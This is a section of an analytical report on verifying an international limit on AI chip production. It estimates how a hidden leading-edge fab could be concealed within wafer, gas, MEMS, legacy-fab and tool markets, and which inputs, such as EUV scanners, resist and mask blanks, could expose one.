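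A hidden AI chip fab would need 300 mm wafers because toolmakers build immersion and EUV lithography machines for that size. A verifier could therefore ignore sales of smaller wafers, but this would exclude only a small part of the legitimate trade that could hide a diversion. *西安奕材（688783.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), a report by the Chinese broker 华金证券, cites SEMI data showing that 300 mm wafers made up more than 75% of the wafer area shipped in 2024.

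### The reference plants' share of the market

SEMI's total for 2025 equals the area of about 118 million 300 mm wafers. If 300 mm wafers made up three-quarters of that area, wafer makers shipped about 89 million of them.

Leading-edge logic uses only a small share of 300 mm wafers. SEMI (2025) forecasts that 300 mm fab capacity will grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, which implies a starting capacity of about 8.5 million. SemiMedia (2025), reporting the same forecast, puts capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and over a million in 2026. Dividing 850,000 by 8.5 million gives 300 mm wafers a specificity of about 10%.

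The table below uses a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection. Its last row is based on the OECD's average for advanced-logic fabs, which equals 32,000 wafers of 300 mm a month.

| Account | 300 mm wafers per year | Smaller plant's share | Larger plant's share | Error needed to detect the larger plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All silicon wafers, by area | 118 million | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
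| All 300 mm wafers | 89 million | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| Capacity at 7 nm and below | 12 million | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| One average advanced-logic fab | 384,000 | 9% | 31% | 9.5% |

Market statistics are far too inaccurate for the first three rows. In late October 2025, SEMI forecast shipments of 12,824 million square inches for the year. The final figure was 149 million higher, a difference of about 1.4 million wafers, or 11 times the larger plant's yearly needs. In the second quarter of 2026, SEMI recorded a rise of 9.1%, or 2.7 million wafers, from the previous quarter.

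Estimates of the market's size also differ. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) puts 2025 wafer revenue at $13.4 billion, 18% more than SEMI's $11.4 billion, possibly because the two estimates cover different products or suppliers. SEMI's shipment figures include new test wafers but leave out reclaimed wafers, which specialist firms strip and polish for reuse. A verifier would also need those firms' records.

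Wafer demand is growing fastest in the part of the market a hidden AI chip fab would belong to. Siltronic expects servers, which used 18% of wafer area in 2025, to use 44% more in 2026. The increase of about 9 million wafers is nearly 80 times what the larger plant would use in a year.

### What a wafer's specification can reveal

A verifier could reduce the background by counting only wafers suited to leading-edge logic. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes three main types: polished wafers for memory, epitaxial wafers for complex processors, and wafers with low electrical resistance for power chips. Suppliers make *epitaxial* wafers by growing a thin layer of very pure, almost defect-free silicon on a polished wafer.

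High-bandwidth memory and AI processors normally start on different types of wafer, so a memory fab that began ordering epitaxial wafers would attract attention. Such orders would stand out less at other fabs, because makers of older logic chips and image sensors also buy epitaxial wafers, and many power chips use a thicker epitaxial layer on a low-resistance base.

Even if logic could be separated perfectly from everything else, the logic market would still be large. Siltronic's breakdown of 2025 demand puts logic of all kinds at between a quarter and two-fifths of the total, or roughly 30 to 45 million wafers. Leading-edge fabs would account for about a third of that. With a 5% error, the threshold would still be at least 5 million wafers a year.

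Finer specifications could separate leading-edge wafers from other logic wafers. They cover the size and number of particles, the flatness of the surface up to the edge, and the amount of each metal. But the required values depend on the customer's process, and a cautious legacy fab might order better wafers than it needs. A hidden fab could also accept slightly worse wafers and a lower yield, so an order below the usual leading-edge standard would not prove that the buyer makes older chips.

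Wafer makers' records contain most of this information. Siltronic sells mainly to chipmakers, and its specifications define many parameters for each product. The Shanghai Stock Exchange seems to assume that other wafer makers can sort their sales similarly. In 2026 it asked the Chinese supplier 沪硅产业 to explain its losses with prices and costs broken down by diameter, use (logic, memory, analogue or power) and type (polished or epitaxial), according to the company's auditor, 立信会计师事务所 (2026).

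Customs data are much less useful. The international customs code for doped silicon wafers, 3818.00, covers every diameter and includes solar wafers, although some countries subdivide it. An official who knows only a shipment's code, weight and value might infer the wafers' diameter from the price, but not whether the buyer makes processors or display drivers.

The buyer's identity can provide some of the missing information. The OECD found that 96% of fabs able to make logic chips below 20 nm make nothing else. More than 88% of fabs for common types of memory are similarly specialised, compared with only about 25% of fabs that make older logic chips. A specialised memory fab has few believable reasons to buy wafers for processors, but a legacy fab that makes a mix of products on 300 mm wafers may have several.

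Wafer sales also leave records in contracts and customer trials. Before a chipmaker buys wafers from a new factory, it tests samples and approves them for its process. Siltronic's newest factory in Singapore began operating in early 2024 and completed its main customer approvals in July 2025. Siltronic expects to sell up to 80% of the factory's output under long-term agreements. A verifier with access to such agreements would know years in advance how many wafers each large customer expected to take, and could ask about extra orders or about approvals by an unfamiliar buyer.

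Wafer makers outside the leading group may be harder to monitor. The five largest suppliers meet about 75% of world demand. For 300 mm wafers, the five largest are all outside China and shipped about 80% of the total in 2024, according to 华金证券. The remaining fifth is around 18 million wafers a year, of which the larger plant would need 0.7%.

Within a declared fab, wafers are easier to account for than gas because inspectors can count them. Most carry a laser-engraved identification mark, so inspectors could compare the wafers delivered with those finished, scrapped or still in stock. Test wafers would be the main weakness, and inspectors would have to track them as carefully as the rest. If an average advanced-logic fab bought one test wafer for every five wafers it turned into chips, it would buy 6,400 test wafers a month, more than twice what the smaller plant needs.

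### MEMS and deep etching

MEMS makers also buy silicon wafers, but not many. They publish little about their volumes, so this estimate is rough. If they sell 30 billion devices a year and each takes up 3 mm², they need about 90,000 m² of silicon, or roughly 3 million 200 mm wafers. That is about 1% of the chip industry's total. Most MEMS factories use 150 or 200 mm wafers, and only a few production lines use 300 mm.

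MEMS production stands out for how deeply it etches. An accelerometer contains a small weight on silicon springs, and freeing them requires narrow trenches tens or hundreds of micrometres deep. Ordinary plasma etching with sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) cannot cut such narrow trenches, because fluorine etches silicon sideways as well as downwards.

MEMS makers solve this by alternating two gases every few seconds, a method called the Bosch process after the German company that developed it:

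1. An SF₆ plasma removes a shallow layer of silicon.
2. A plasma of octafluorocyclobutane (C₄F₈) coats the walls and floor of the trench with a thin polymer similar to Teflon.
3. The SF₆ returns. Ions striking straight down clear the polymer from the floor but leave most of it on the walls, so the next bite goes deeper without getting much wider.

A machine may repeat this cycle hundreds of times on one wafer, so MEMS factories use a lot of SF₆ for their size. At the UN climate panel's default rates, which are very rough for MEMS, they would emit about 170 tonnes a year, compared with about 420 tonnes from chip fabs that process almost 100 times the area.

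None of this is much use for making transistors. The silicon fins in a leading-edge transistor are tens of nanometres high, about a thousandth of the depth of a typical MEMS trench, and etching them takes different machines and gases. MEMS lithography is also far too coarse, since many devices have no feature smaller than a micrometre. Even a small order for 300 mm epitaxial wafers or immersion photoresist would look strange from a factory that makes only MEMS.

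However, the OECD points out that many fabs that can make MEMS also make chips, and that manufacturers increasingly combine the two on one wafer. Chip production at such a fab might explain an order that MEMS production could not.

### Cover for packaging

MEMS production has more in common with how manufacturers connect an AI processor to its memory. *Through-silicon vias*, vertical copper connections through the silicon, join the thin chips in each stack of high-bandwidth memory. In many accelerators, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an *interposer*, a sheet of silicon with fine wiring on top and more of these vias underneath.

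To make the vias, a manufacturer etches holes about 5 to 10 µm wide and 50 to 100 µm deep, usually with the Bosch process. It lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It then bonds the wafer to a temporary support and grinds away the back until the copper shows. MEMS makers also etch deep holes, bond wafers together to seal their devices, and grind wafers thin. The operator of a MEMS factory would therefore have a good explanation for deep etchers, bonders, grinders and regular deliveries of SF₆ and C₄F₈.

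The gas needed to etch interposers would be easy to overlook. If the holes cover 1% of a 300 mm wafer and are 100 µm deep, the etcher removes about 0.17 grams of silicon, which takes at least 0.6 grams of SF₆. Even if 99% of the gas were wasted, a wafer would need only 60 grams.

If each interposer measures 1,700 mm², about twice the area of the processor, roughly 27 fit on a 300 mm wafer and 12 on a 200 mm wafer.

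| To package one processor die per interposer | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies per year | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Interposer wafers per month, 300 mm | 3,400 | 11,000 |
| Interposer wafers per month, 200 mm | 7,600 | 25,000 |
| SF₆ per year, with 99% wasted, on 300 mm wafers | 2.4 tonnes | 8 tonnes |

MEMS makers emit 170 tonnes of SF₆, so they must buy at least that much. With a 5% error, the threshold would be at least 28 tonnes, well above either plant's use. Makers of electrical switchgear, who use SF₆ as an insulator, buy far more than MEMS makers do.

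Diversion would be easier to detect from wafer volumes. The OECD reports that fabs for power, analogue and older logic chips average 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of 200 mm a month. In a MEMS factory at the lower end of that range, interposers for the smaller plant would take up a quarter of production, and those for the larger plant more than four-fifths. An inspector would notice diversion on either scale by comparing the factory's wafer purchases with its sensor sales.

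Tool size is a weaker obstacle for interposers than for transistors. Interposers fit on 200 mm wafers, though many of the machines that attach processors to them are designed for 300 mm wafers. Fine copper wiring is a bigger problem, because a factory that makes only MEMS often has no equipment for plating and polishing several layers of it. It also would not normally need machines that place memory stacks on an interposer with micrometre accuracy. These machines would be better warning signs than gas orders, as would 300 mm deep etchers at a company that makes all its products on smaller wafers.

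MEMS makers offer little cover for the memory itself. Memory fabs use 300 mm wafers and normally etch the vias partway through production, before they finish the wiring. The larger reference plant's 27,000 to 54,000 memory wafers a month would also have a quarter to half the total area of the wafers that all MEMS makers process.

Image-sensor makers would provide better cover for packaging than most MEMS makers. They commonly use 300 mm wafers, bond a wafer of light sensors to a wafer of logic circuits, and grind the sensor wafer down to a few micrometres so that light can enter from the back. Many also make copper connections between the two wafers. A verifier looking for hidden packaging lines would therefore need to inspect image-sensor factories as well as MEMS factories.

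## Legacy chip fabs as cover for tools and whole production lines

A legacy-chip fab could plausibly buy much more of what a hidden AI chip fab needs than a display, solar or MEMS factory could, because it runs the same steps on silicon wafers. The other factories each have a believable reason to buy only some of it.

### The same machines on the same wafers

Legacy and leading-edge fabs overlap most at 40 nm and below. Fabs in this range use only 300 mm wafers, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report on chipmaking tool sales to China by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The OECD reports that logic processes in this range also depend on DUV immersion lithography.

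Legacy chip fabs are common and still growing. Li (2026) reports in *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* that a Chinese company has brought a 40 nm process into stable mass production and is expanding a 300 mm line in Wuxi.

The immersion machines that print 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm ones. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i to reach more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. It adds that most deposition, etching, cleaning, measurement and ion-implantation tools for 7 nm, and even 5 nm, would be plausible purchases for a 28 nm line.

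American export rules reflect this overlap. They ban sales to anyone in China of more than three dozen types of tools needed only for advanced production. For "node-agnostic" tools, which legacy and advanced fabs both need, the rules restrict only certain buyers. A Chinese company outside that group can buy them freely for a legacy fab.

A hidden fab would need few immersion machines. Patel and colleagues (2023) assume that a 7 nm wafer needs up to 60 immersion exposures and that each machine makes about 165 exposures an hour, half the rate ASML advertises for a newer version. At that rate, a machine running three-quarters of the time would make about 89,000 exposures a month, so the smaller reference plant would need two or three machines and the larger one about seven.

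Those numbers are small compared with ordinary sales. The House committee found that Chinese buyers bought 26% of ASML's immersion machines in 2022 and 70% in 2024. If ASML sold about 130 in 2024, around 90 went to China, and the smaller plant's machines would be 2–3% of China's purchases that year.

A hidden plant would be even harder to detect from spending totals. Chinese fabs paid the five largest toolmakers $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. If the tools for a 7 nm line cost $200 million per thousand monthly wafer starts, which is only a rough guess, equipping the smaller plant would cost $600 million and the larger one $2 billion. With a 5% error in predicted spending, the detection threshold would be over $6 billion.

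Machines are easier to verify than gases in one respect, because inspectors can count them. Each large tool has a serial number, and its maker normally installs and services it. It is harder to establish where each machine is now and what it is making.

### How much legacy capacity there is

China is the most useful example because it has the most legacy capacity and American sanctions have led outsiders to study its fabs closely. The OECD's database of the world's fabs, which describes them as of September 2025, measures capacity in 200 mm wafer equivalents, so each 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25. On this scale, the larger reference plant would start 22,500 wafers a month and the smaller one 6,750.

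The OECD classifies logic chips at 20 nm and above as mature and those below 20 nm as advanced. The last column below assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection.

| Account | Wafer starts per month (200 mm equivalent) | Smaller plant's share | Larger plant's share | Error needed to detect the larger plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature logic in China | 4.23 million | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
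| Advanced logic in China | 0.39 million | 1.7% | 6% | 1.8% |
| One average mature-logic fab | 47,000 | 14% | 48% | 15% |

Nobody can predict a national industry's needs to within 0.2%. Chinese companies were also planning or building another 810,000 wafer starts per month of mature-logic capacity, 36 times the larger plant's capacity. Other countries offer less cover, because the larger plant would equal 0.9% of Taiwan's mature-logic capacity and 1.8% of Japan's.

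The 4.23 million figure probably overstates the capacity that could provide cover. The OECD counts a fab's whole capacity once for every type of chip the fab can make, and about three-quarters of mature-logic fabs can also make other types. A fab with 40,000 wafer starts that offers both logic and analogue chips adds 40,000 to each total, even if nearly all its wafers are analogue. The figure also includes 200 mm fabs, whose tools a leading-edge line could not use. If only a quarter of the capacity provided cover, the larger plant's share would rise to about 2%, and a verifier would still need an error below 0.7%.

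Other gaps in the data make the legacy industry look smaller than it is. The OECD could not assign 375 of the 1,185 fabs in its data to any chip type, and it left research and pilot lines out of its breakdown. Even a pilot line could make enough AI chips to matter. The OECD also thinks China's true capacity is probably higher than its estimate. Chinese companies have little reason to publish their capacity or how much of it they use, and commercial databases have sometimes added Chinese projects only after the press reported them.

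Even a well-known company's processes are hard to identify. Samsung's website listed eleven generations of logic process when the OECD checked. One commercial database listed five and another eight, and some of their entries did not match the company's. SEMI's database gives only one feature size for each fab, often the finest it can make, so a fab listed as 40 nm may also run 65, 90 and 130 nm processes. Neither database shows how many wafers go through each type of process, which a verifier would need to know to estimate a fab's gas use.

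Mixed production also makes that estimate unstable. Advanced-logic fabs are easier to model because almost all of them make only advanced logic, while a mature-logic fab can switch between logic, analogue and power chips as demand changes. More than half of China's capacity belongs to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, so the mix can change with each new customer.

A legacy fab could support a hidden AI chip line by sending its machines to another site, processing another fab's wafers, or making the AI chips itself. There is a different kind of evidence for each.

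### Machines that move to another site

In 2023, Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had bought tools for 28 nm production and was using them for 7 nm. SMIC does make 7 nm chips, which other companies have taken apart and examined. For the claim about the tools, Patel and colleagues relied on industry sources and published no record of a particular machine being switched from 28 nm to 7 nm production.

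*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes rules so weak that a toolmaker can deliver machines to a warehouse and the buyer can later install them in any fab. This makes diversion possible, but the article does not trace an actual case.

The House committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them. It wrote that buyers "could be diverting" the older machines to advanced production. Other factors could also explain the orders. Chinese companies were building many 28 nm and 40 nm lines, memory makers also use immersion machines, and buyers had reason to stock up.

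Patel and colleagues' 2024 article attributes much of the surge in tool sales to Chinese companies buying before the rules could tighten. Some of these stockpiled tools could still be in crates when a treaty took effect, and an inspector who began with a list of working machines would miss them. Toolmakers' delivery records would be the best way to find them.

Purchases can also shift between related companies. Using Lam Research's sales figures, the House committee calculated that the American toolmaker sold about $900 million less in 2024 than in 2023 to Chinese firms already under US restrictions, and about $2 billion more to firms that were restricted only later. The committee infers that the second group was taking over the first group's role. This pattern gives verifiers a reason to add up purchases across firms with the same owner.

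In the best-documented enforcement case, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, penalised the toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary for their own shipments. According to BIS's 2026 *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company shipped or tried to ship ion implanters to SMIC and its subsidiaries 56 times without a licence between November 2020 and July 2022. The equipment was worth about $126 million. BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in its history.

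Applied Materials had built this equipment in Massachusetts and exported it directly. As restrictions approached, it began to build the machines partly in Massachusetts and finish them in South Korea before they went to China. Their outer enclosures and wafer-handling units came separately from Singapore. Someone who checked only one country's customs records would therefore have seen part of a machine, or parts bound for a Korean factory.

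This case proves that restricted tools reached a restricted company, but not that anyone moved a machine from a legacy line to an advanced one, because SMIC was the intended customer. The settlement came more than three and a half years after the last shipment, although investigators must have known about the case well before then.

SMIC also received many tools lawfully. The House committee reviewed two toolmakers' licence applications for sales to SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 of 196 from one company and 39 of 66 from the other. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not tools for advanced chips. But a deposition or cleaning machine licensed for an older process may work just as well on a newer one, and SMIC had production lines for both.

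Trade statistics are a poor guide to where equipment ends up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so Taiwanese goods that reach China through a third country appear only in China's figures for trade between the two. A machine moved between two sites in the same country would not appear in trade statistics at all.

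### Wafers that visit another building

Fabs can share machines without moving them. Wafers travel around a modern fab in sealed boxes on an overhead track, and a covered bridge can extend that track into the building next door. A wafer could cross for one etching step and return an hour later.

Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a bridge connects two of SMIC's fabs. One was making advanced logic, including AI chips, and was on the US Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The other could import most tools because it ran only "legacy processes". They consider the pair effectively one fab and question whether nothing is shared across the bridge.

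The question is fair, but it is not evidence. A satellite photograph can show that a bridge exists, but not which wafers cross it or which machines process them. Companies also have ordinary reasons to connect buildings, such as moving work between them when a machine breaks down.

The same article describes other neighbours around Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that designs the Ascend AI chips. Pengjin, a start-up that makes gallium nitride chips, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced-logic company on the Entity List. In Shenzhen, a company called Pensun had a new fab next to one of SMIC's. Only one company in each pair was on the list. Here too, the companies' proximity is visible, but any sharing between them is a guess.

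Some of these links involve ownership as well as location. The House committee found that one subsidiary of Shenzhen's state investment agency owned PXW, two other chipmakers and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019, and the committee concludes that Huawei also directs fabs that are formally independent. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

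Huawei's role has since become more open. FACTA's *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」／28年までに内製化70％の国家戦略* (2026) reports that the company has begun setting up manufacturing sites and is using subsidiaries and affiliates to bring the whole chip supply chain under its control.

Treaty inspectors should track material use across connected buildings as a combined total. Suppose two linked fabs each use 100 tonnes of a gas a year, inspectors can predict each fab's needs to within 5 tonnes, and a hidden production line draws 15 tonnes from each. The detection threshold for either building alone is about 16 tonnes, so the amount taken from each would fall just below it. The threshold for the two together is 23 tonnes, which the combined diversion of 30 tonnes would exceed.

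### A legacy fab that makes the chips itself

Most proposed checks on a fab's supply chain are designed to detect goods diverted to the wrong place. If a declared legacy fab starts making AI chips, its gases, wafers and machines all stay at the declared address, its purchase records are all accurate, and the only false record is the declaration of what the fab produces.

A fab's own description of its process is weak evidence. Patel and colleagues give the example of CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory. American controls in 2022 covered its newest process, but regulators measured feature size differently in the 2023 rules, which put the same process just outside the controls. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Anyone can check the name change, but Patel and colleagues only hint at the motive.

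Wafer purchases would not reveal that a legacy fab had switched some of its production to AI chips, because 7 nm and 28 nm chips are both made on 300 mm wafers. An average mature-logic fab starts the equivalent of about 20,900 of these wafers a month. If it used 3,000 of them for AI chips, its total wafer order could stay the same, although some of the wafers might need a tighter specification.

Gas use would rise because a leading-edge wafer goes through more steps. If it needs twice as much gas as a 28 nm wafer, those 3,000 wafers would raise the fab's total by 14%. An inspector who could predict the fab's gas use to within 5% would have about a 90% chance of noticing. With a 10% error, which may be more realistic for a fab that often changes its products, the chance would fall to about 40%. At the larger plant's scale, gas use would rise by 48%, and even an inspector with a 10% error would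 almost certainly notice.

Operating data from the machines might help reveal misuse. According to Patel and colleagues' 2024 article, all advanced tools send some detailed information to their makers' support staff. This data could show that a machine bought for 28 nm production was running much longer sequences of steps than 28 nm chips need. But Chinese security law forbids American companies to pass this data to foreign parties, so a treaty would have to require China and other members to allow such transfers, in addition to any inspections.

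### What limits conversion

Immersion lithography would be the tightest constraint. A 28 nm wafer needs perhaps a dozen immersion exposures, so an average legacy fab running only 28 nm wafers could operate with about three immersion machines. Patel and colleagues put the figure for a 7 nm wafer at 40 critical layers, or 60 if SMIC used its best machines for every layer. Making 3,000 7 nm wafers a month would use between half and three-quarters of the fab's immersion capacity.

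The operator would therefore have to give up much of the fab's legacy production or install about two more immersion machines. A drop in production would leave customers short of chips, and ASML would have records of any new machines it supplied. Idle capacity would reduce the need for either. The OECD says it is hard to judge from outside whether mature-logic fabs have more capacity than they need, so an inspector would want to know how busy each machine was before a treaty began.

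Below 22 nm, chipmakers switch from flat transistors to ones with raised silicon fins, which the OECD says makes design and production more complex and costly. A 28 nm fab has never made such fins and may lack some of the equipment that US rules keep out of China. It would also need more etching and deposition machines for multi-patterning.

Yield is harder to judge because none of the sources cited here had access to SMIC's own figures. In 2023, Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC's 7 nm process had about 0.14 defects per cm², roughly twice TSMC's level. Under Murphy's formula, that gives a yield of 36% for an 800 mm² AI die, a little below the 50% baseline for the reference plants. A year later, SemiAnalysis reported rumours of poor yields on SMIC's advanced chips, especially large ones. The House committee also thinks SMIC's efficiency and yield may be much lower when it uses older immersion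 machines for 7 nm.

A poor yield might not discourage a government. SMIC has kept developing its processes despite these costs. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's latest process, which doesn't use EUV, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6 nm process, although its chips are slower and less efficient than those from current processes.

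The number of trained people may matter as much as the machines. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC recruited many engineers who had worked at TSMC, which suggests that experience with older chips was not enough. A legacy fab would need similar recruits, and dozens or hundreds of its existing staff would see unfamiliar wafers and recipes and might talk about them. There are no public data on how many specialists a small converted line would need.

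There is indirect market evidence that legacy fabs are difficult to convert to advanced production. China has about eleven times as much mature-logic capacity as advanced-logic capacity, and its AI companies badly want more advanced capacity. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm production as a more immediate constraint on the industry than chip design. If conversion were easy, SMIC and its rivals would presumably have converted more legacy fabs.

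That argument applies better to commercial production than to a secret line. Foreign governments have withheld tools from SMIC, and a company that sells chips has to make large volumes at reasonable cost. A state that wanted only 3,000 wafers a month could choose its best-equipped legacy fab, so averages may be misleading.

Outsiders also cannot measure China's known AI chip production very well. The House committee cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, press reports of about 250,000, and an independent analysis that put the number at 800,000. The lowest and highest figures differ by 600,000 chips, which is about what the smaller reference plant could make in a year if each accelerator contained two dies.

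### Whether to treat a country's fabs as one

American policymakers disagree about how to regulate tools that suit both legacy and advanced fabs. Existing rules for most of these tools depend on the buyer and the *end use* (what the buyer intends to make). Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that these rules cannot work because new companies can appear faster than officials can list them. They want regulators to treat all fabs in China as "fungible", or interchangeable, and to assume that nobody can control a tool's use once it enters the country.

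The House committee reached much the same conclusion. It recommends a China-wide restriction on sales of any tool that can process 300 mm wafers, a category it says would be almost impossible to design around. It would allow exceptions where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in quantity.

All five toolmakers told the committee that they had complied with export law or had procedures to do so, and the committee did not accuse them of breaking it. According to Patel and colleagues, the companies argue in their lobbying that tighter controls would hand their Chinese sales to foreign competitors and leave less money for research. Two members of Congress from California wrote that some firms risked a "death spiral".

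Patel and colleagues reply that the American companies' profit margins and research spending rose in the two years after the first controls. This is good evidence that the existing controls did little harm, but weaker evidence about a ban on sales to all of China, because the same article attributes the higher margins mainly to Chinese demand. China provided 39% of the five toolmakers' revenue in 2024, and nobody knows how much of that they could replace.

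A country-wide rule would also affect companies that nobody suspects of diversion. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest Korean memory makers, have fabs in China that need new tools and parts. In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, 고 (2026) expects that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law that would also bind suppliers in allied countries, would make it harder for them to upgrade those fabs. 고 adds that the two companies might gain overall if the law slowed their Chinese competitors.

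China objects to the whole approach. In July 2026, as US lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). BIS tightened its rules again in November, and Nanos and colleagues expected further legislation.

Another objection is that bans encourage Chinese companies to make their own tools. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reached this conclusion. By the House committee's figures, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, although the committee found none had yet produced a commercially viable immersion machine. Foreign-owned fabs may eventually buy Chinese tools too. *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese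 chips as hedge against US controls* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two Korean companies have been testing Chinese etching machines for their fabs in China, though both deny it.

For a treaty, this last objection matters more than the toolmakers' profits. Today, five companies in three countries make at least 80% of the world's chipmaking tools, and their delivery and service records are the best guide to where the machines are. As Chinese suppliers replace these companies, those records will cover less of the industry. A treaty would then depend on China disclosing its own toolmakers' records.

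Verifiers would want one national register of every relevant tool, whichever company bought it, because trucks can move tools between fabs and fabs joined by bridges can share them. A national total would work badly for gases and chemicals, because it hides diversions that a single plant's account would reveal. Inspectors should combine plant accounts only where the buildings or owners are connected.

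Legacy fabs would not all need the same attention. The OECD lists 244 fabs that can make mature logic and 48 that can make advanced logic, so monitoring both groups closely would cover about six times as many sites as monitoring only the advanced ones. Sorting fabs by their equipment would shorten the list. A fab with 200 mm tools and no immersion machines could not make leading-edge chips without a visible rebuilding programme, but a 300 mm fab with several immersion machines could make them, whatever products it declares.

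## Inputs used mainly for leading-edge chips

Legacy fabs have an ordinary reason to buy most of what a hidden AI chip fab needs, but they have no use for a few machines and materials that suppliers developed for the densest chips. A legacy fab would find it harder to explain an order for one of these. The value of such orders to a verifier depends on who else places them and whether a hidden fab would need the inputs at all.

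### How much specificity helps

An input's specificity is the share of its total use that goes to leading-edge logic. If s is the specificity, h is the amount that a hidden fab uses and L is the amount that all declared leading-edge logic fabs use, then total legitimate demand is L/s, and:

hidden fab's use as a share of demand = s × h/L

The smaller reference plant would start 0.3% as many wafers as declared fabs can start at 7 nm and below, and the larger one 1.0%. If every leading-edge wafer takes a similar amount of some input, the plants' shares of demand for it could not exceed these figures, even at 100% specificity. With a 5% error, the detection threshold is 16% of demand, so high specificity cannot make either plant visible in a market total.

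Inputs used mainly for leading-edge chips have fewer customers to check. Only TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron use EUV lithography in mass production, so even a small order for EUV supplies from almost any other buyer would need an explanation. Identifying who is buying is much easier than determining whether a market has bought 1% too much. This approach fails if the hidden line is inside one of those five companies' fabs, where inspectors would have to rely on the plant's own accounts.

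### EUV scanners and their supplies

EUV scanners can print, in one exposure, fine lines that DUV tools can make only through multi-patterning. 28 nm chips, displays and MEMS have no features fine enough to justify an EUV scanner, and most solar factories don't use lithography.

ASML was still the only maker of EUV systems in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). It sold 44 of them in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report. Its capacity for 2026 is around 65 standard EUV systems, with 30% more planned for 2027, according to ASML's *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026).

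A hidden fab would need very few EUV scanners. *EUV Photoresist Materials*, a market summary from Mordor Intelligence, reports that TSMC now patterns more than 20 layers with EUV. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and a scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour for three-quarters of the time, one scanner can make about 55,000 exposures a month. The smaller plant would then need one or two scanners and the larger one four. That range is 2–6% of ASML's output in 2026.

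Those machines would be hard to lose track of. In July 2026, ASML told investors that orders nearly filled its 2027 capacity for standard EUV machines, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by October, customers were still raising their forecasts beyond the planned expansion. If a scanner went elsewhere, the customer who ordered it would lack capacity it had waited years for. Scanners also depend on ASML after delivery. Service and upgrades brought in a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025, so even the owner of a machine bought long before a treaty would probably still request parts.

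EUV photoresist is specialized because it has to absorb 13.5 nm light and form a sharp pattern from relatively few photons, which resists for longer wavelengths do poorly. *I, Semiconductor* (Patel, 2022) reports that in early 2022 three Japanese firms made all EUV photoresist, and a fourth, Tokyo Electron, made every machine that coats wafers with it. Other suppliers have since entered the market, but there are still few.

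Estimates of the size of the EUV photoresist market vary widely. For 2025, Mordor Intelligence estimates $378 million. MarketPublishers' *Global EUV Photoresist and Developers Market* (2026) estimates $296 million, and another MarketPublishers report with the same title estimates $246 million. The two lower figures include developer as well as resist, so estimates for resist alone would differ even more. Semiconductor Digest cites a forecast by the research firm TECHCET that EUV resist sales would rise 38% in 2025.

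Exposure counts give an estimate of the specificity of EUV supplies. As a rough guess, fabs expose 8 million logic wafers a year with EUV, 15 times each, and 12 million memory wafers three times each. Logic would then account for 120 million of 156 million exposures, or 77%. The smaller plant would add 0.7 million exposures a year and the larger one 2.4 million, or 0.5% and 1.5% of the total. Their resist would cost roughly $1–2 million and $4–6 million a year.

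EUV masks are mirrors, because ordinary mask glass absorbs the light. Each mask starts as a *mask blank*, an unpatterned plate of glass that barely expands when heated, coated with 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers and then a film that absorbs EUV light. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make most of these blanks. A plant that prints one chip design with 20 EUV layers might need only 40 blanks a year, including spares, whether it starts 3,000 wafers a month or 10,000.

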